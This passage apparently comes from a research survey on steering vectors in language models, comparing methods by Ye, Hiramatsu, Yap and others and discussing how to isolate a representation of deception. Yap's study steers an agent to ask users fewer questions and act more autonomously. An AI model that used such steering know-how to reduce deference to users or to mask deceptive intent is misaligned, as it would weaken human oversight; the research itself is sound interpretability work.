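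Ye and colleagues found that steering vectors from prompts that asked for a behaviour, taken at the last token before the reply, succeeded 48 per cent of the time on average across three models. Vectors averaged over replies that showed the behaviour succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. For example, activations from a reply full of emoji produced a poor vector for making the model use emoji. They conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what the text already contains.

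Style is a difficult case because a model in the middle of a cheerful reply is also about to continue it cheerfully. The researchers therefore added 16 tasks in which the model completes a relation, such as giving the opposite of "big". Once the answer "small" is in the text, the model has finished the task. Vectors taken just before the answer worked far better than vectors averaged over text that included it.

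They then tried to remove the execution-related part from the weaker vectors. They used activations from just before the behaviour to compute a direction $u$ that captures the main difference between examples with and without the target. They then subtracted each steering vector's projection onto $u$ from that vector.

| Source of the vector | Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
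| Prompt and reply | Gemma-2-9B | 52.1% | 30.5% |
| Prompt and reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Prompt and reply | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.7% | 33.4% |
| Reply only | Gemma-2-9B | 28.1% | 20.8% |
| Reply only | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.9% | 8.7% |
| Reply only | Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 12.3% |

After $u$ was removed, vectors from prompts and replies kept 59 to 65 per cent of their original success rate, so $u$ is only part of what makes them work. The remainder may contain more than the concept, since execution may involve more than one direction. The experiment only compared each vector before and after the removal. Removing an unrelated direction of the same length would show how much of the drop is specific to $u$.

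Activations just before the behaviour also contain information about the question, the format of the conversation and the beginning of the reply. To remove this information, Ye and colleagues ran the model on the same final question and beginning of the reply, without the instructions and examples that ask for the behaviour, and subtracted the resulting activations. The activations from the two runs had cosine similarities of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.55 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen, so much of each activation was common to both. For vectors computed by averaging, the subtraction raised the success rate in Gemma from 29 to 86 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for an ordinary contrast with examples of other behaviour.

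In this method, the shared component is whatever the model computes for the same ending without the request. The method works well for steering, but it would not isolate the act of deceiving. As with the instruction pairs in the previous section, the difference would contain the effects of both the concept and the behaviour. Separating them would also require a prompt that mentions deception just as prominently when the model is not about to deceive. Ye and colleagues come closest to this with the relation tasks, where the text still contains the answer after the model has produced it.

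### Splitting one difference into several concepts

The specific component of a condition may itself combine several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) compared medical questions and answers with general ones, and unsafe replies with safe ones. It paired each token's activation in the first group with the most similar activation in a batch from the second, and subtracted. This should cancel much of what the paired tokens have in common.

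They then trained an SAE on the differences, with just 16 atoms, of which four were active on average. Its decoder has no constant term, so it reconstructs each difference as a sum of atoms with nonnegative weights. A group of language models interpreted the atoms by comparing replies with and without steering, and kept those that seemed relevant, consistent and distinct from one another. This left two to seven atoms for each combination of dataset, model and layer.

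For the medical data in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the selected atoms concerned cell signalling, treatments, research studies and diseases. Steering with the ordinary difference of means produced a mixture of such topics. To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the most prominent concept that steering introduced into each of 128 replies. The average similarity between these descriptions was 0.21 for the difference of means and 0.33 for the atoms. The atoms were more consistent on average in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer.

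The unsafe examples also produced atoms for refusing, so the components of a labelled difference can oppose one another.

Hiramatsu and colleagues claim only that the atoms have distinguishable effects, not that they are perpendicular. Some of that distinctness comes from the selection, since they told the language models to discard overlapping concepts. To check this, they applied the same selection to randomly chosen individual differences. The selection explained part of the improvement, but in most settings the SAE produced more usable directions, and more consistent ones, than the random differences did.

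Among these methods, this one most resembles MCA, because it represents each vector with a few atoms. But it learns a single dictionary from the differences, and the selection takes place afterwards, whereas MCA starts with two dictionaries. The other studies use different constraints instead:

- Sharma and colleagues require perpendicular subspaces with few dimensions.
- Shao and colleagues require variation in every task.
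- Li and Kasneci set limits on changes in the model's output.
- Ye and colleagues subtract activations from matched prompts.

The analysis of refusals also removes the decision only once and treats what remains as the reasons. This is like stopping MCA after its first pass.

### Perpendicular vectors with overlapping effects

Two steering vectors may change behaviour in the same way without sharing a component. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tried to control five traits of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B when it acts as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference. He trained SAEs on the model's activations and then a linear probe for each trait on the SAE codes. He multiplied each SAE atom by its probe weight and summed the results to get the steering vector for each trait.

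Yap ran the model 1,800 times on 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, read and write files or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were questions to the user. Steering with the autonomy vector at twice the basic strength reduced the average number of questions per task from 1.04 to 0.12 and raised the average number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

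In the best setting for each trait, all five vectors reduced the number of questions by 0.45 to 0.87 standard deviations, although the reduction for persistence was not statistically significant. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly control a single tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user. He counts the persistence and risk vectors as failures because they did not reliably replace the questions with other actions.

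The vectors for tool use and risk come from the same layer and the same SAE, which makes them easy to compare. Their cosine similarity is −0.017, and their probes predict the labels almost equally well. At three times the basic strength, the tool-use vector raised tool calls from 1.34 to 4.26 per task, most of them web searches. The risk vector made the model ask the user fewer questions without increasing its other actions. With this vector, the model made no tool calls in 70 per cent of tasks, compared with 38 per cent without steering.

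Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect if later layers combine them. For example, if a later layer responds to the sum of the first two entries of an activation, adding $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ changes its response by the same amount. Two vectors can therefore share an effect without sharing a component in the steered layer.

However, part of the overlap in Yap's results has simpler explanations. He measures autonomy by whether the model asks the user nothing and deference by whether it asks anything, so a change in one is by definition an opposite change in the other. Adding the deference vector also made the model ask fewer questions, although the vector's name suggests the opposite. Because the unsteered model mostly asks questions, any vector that disrupts its tool calls will make it ask fewer.

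A small cosine between the probe vectors for two traits is also limited evidence that the traits are unrelated. A probe gives more weight to features that reliably predict its label than to other features that change with the label, so two traits could change the activations in similar ways and still have perpendicular probe vectors.

The timing of an intervention also matters. Yap found no significant effect when he added the autonomy vector only while the model was writing, but adding it only while the model read the prompt did have an effect. He suggests that reading the prompt sets the model's course of action, which its recurrent layers then carry forward in a running state passed from token to token. Steering worked in the models that Ye and colleagues studied even though they added the vectors only during writing, but those models have a different architecture and the behaviours were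 also different. For a model like Yap's, a split computed only from the tokens of a deceptive reply might miss the component that led to the deception.
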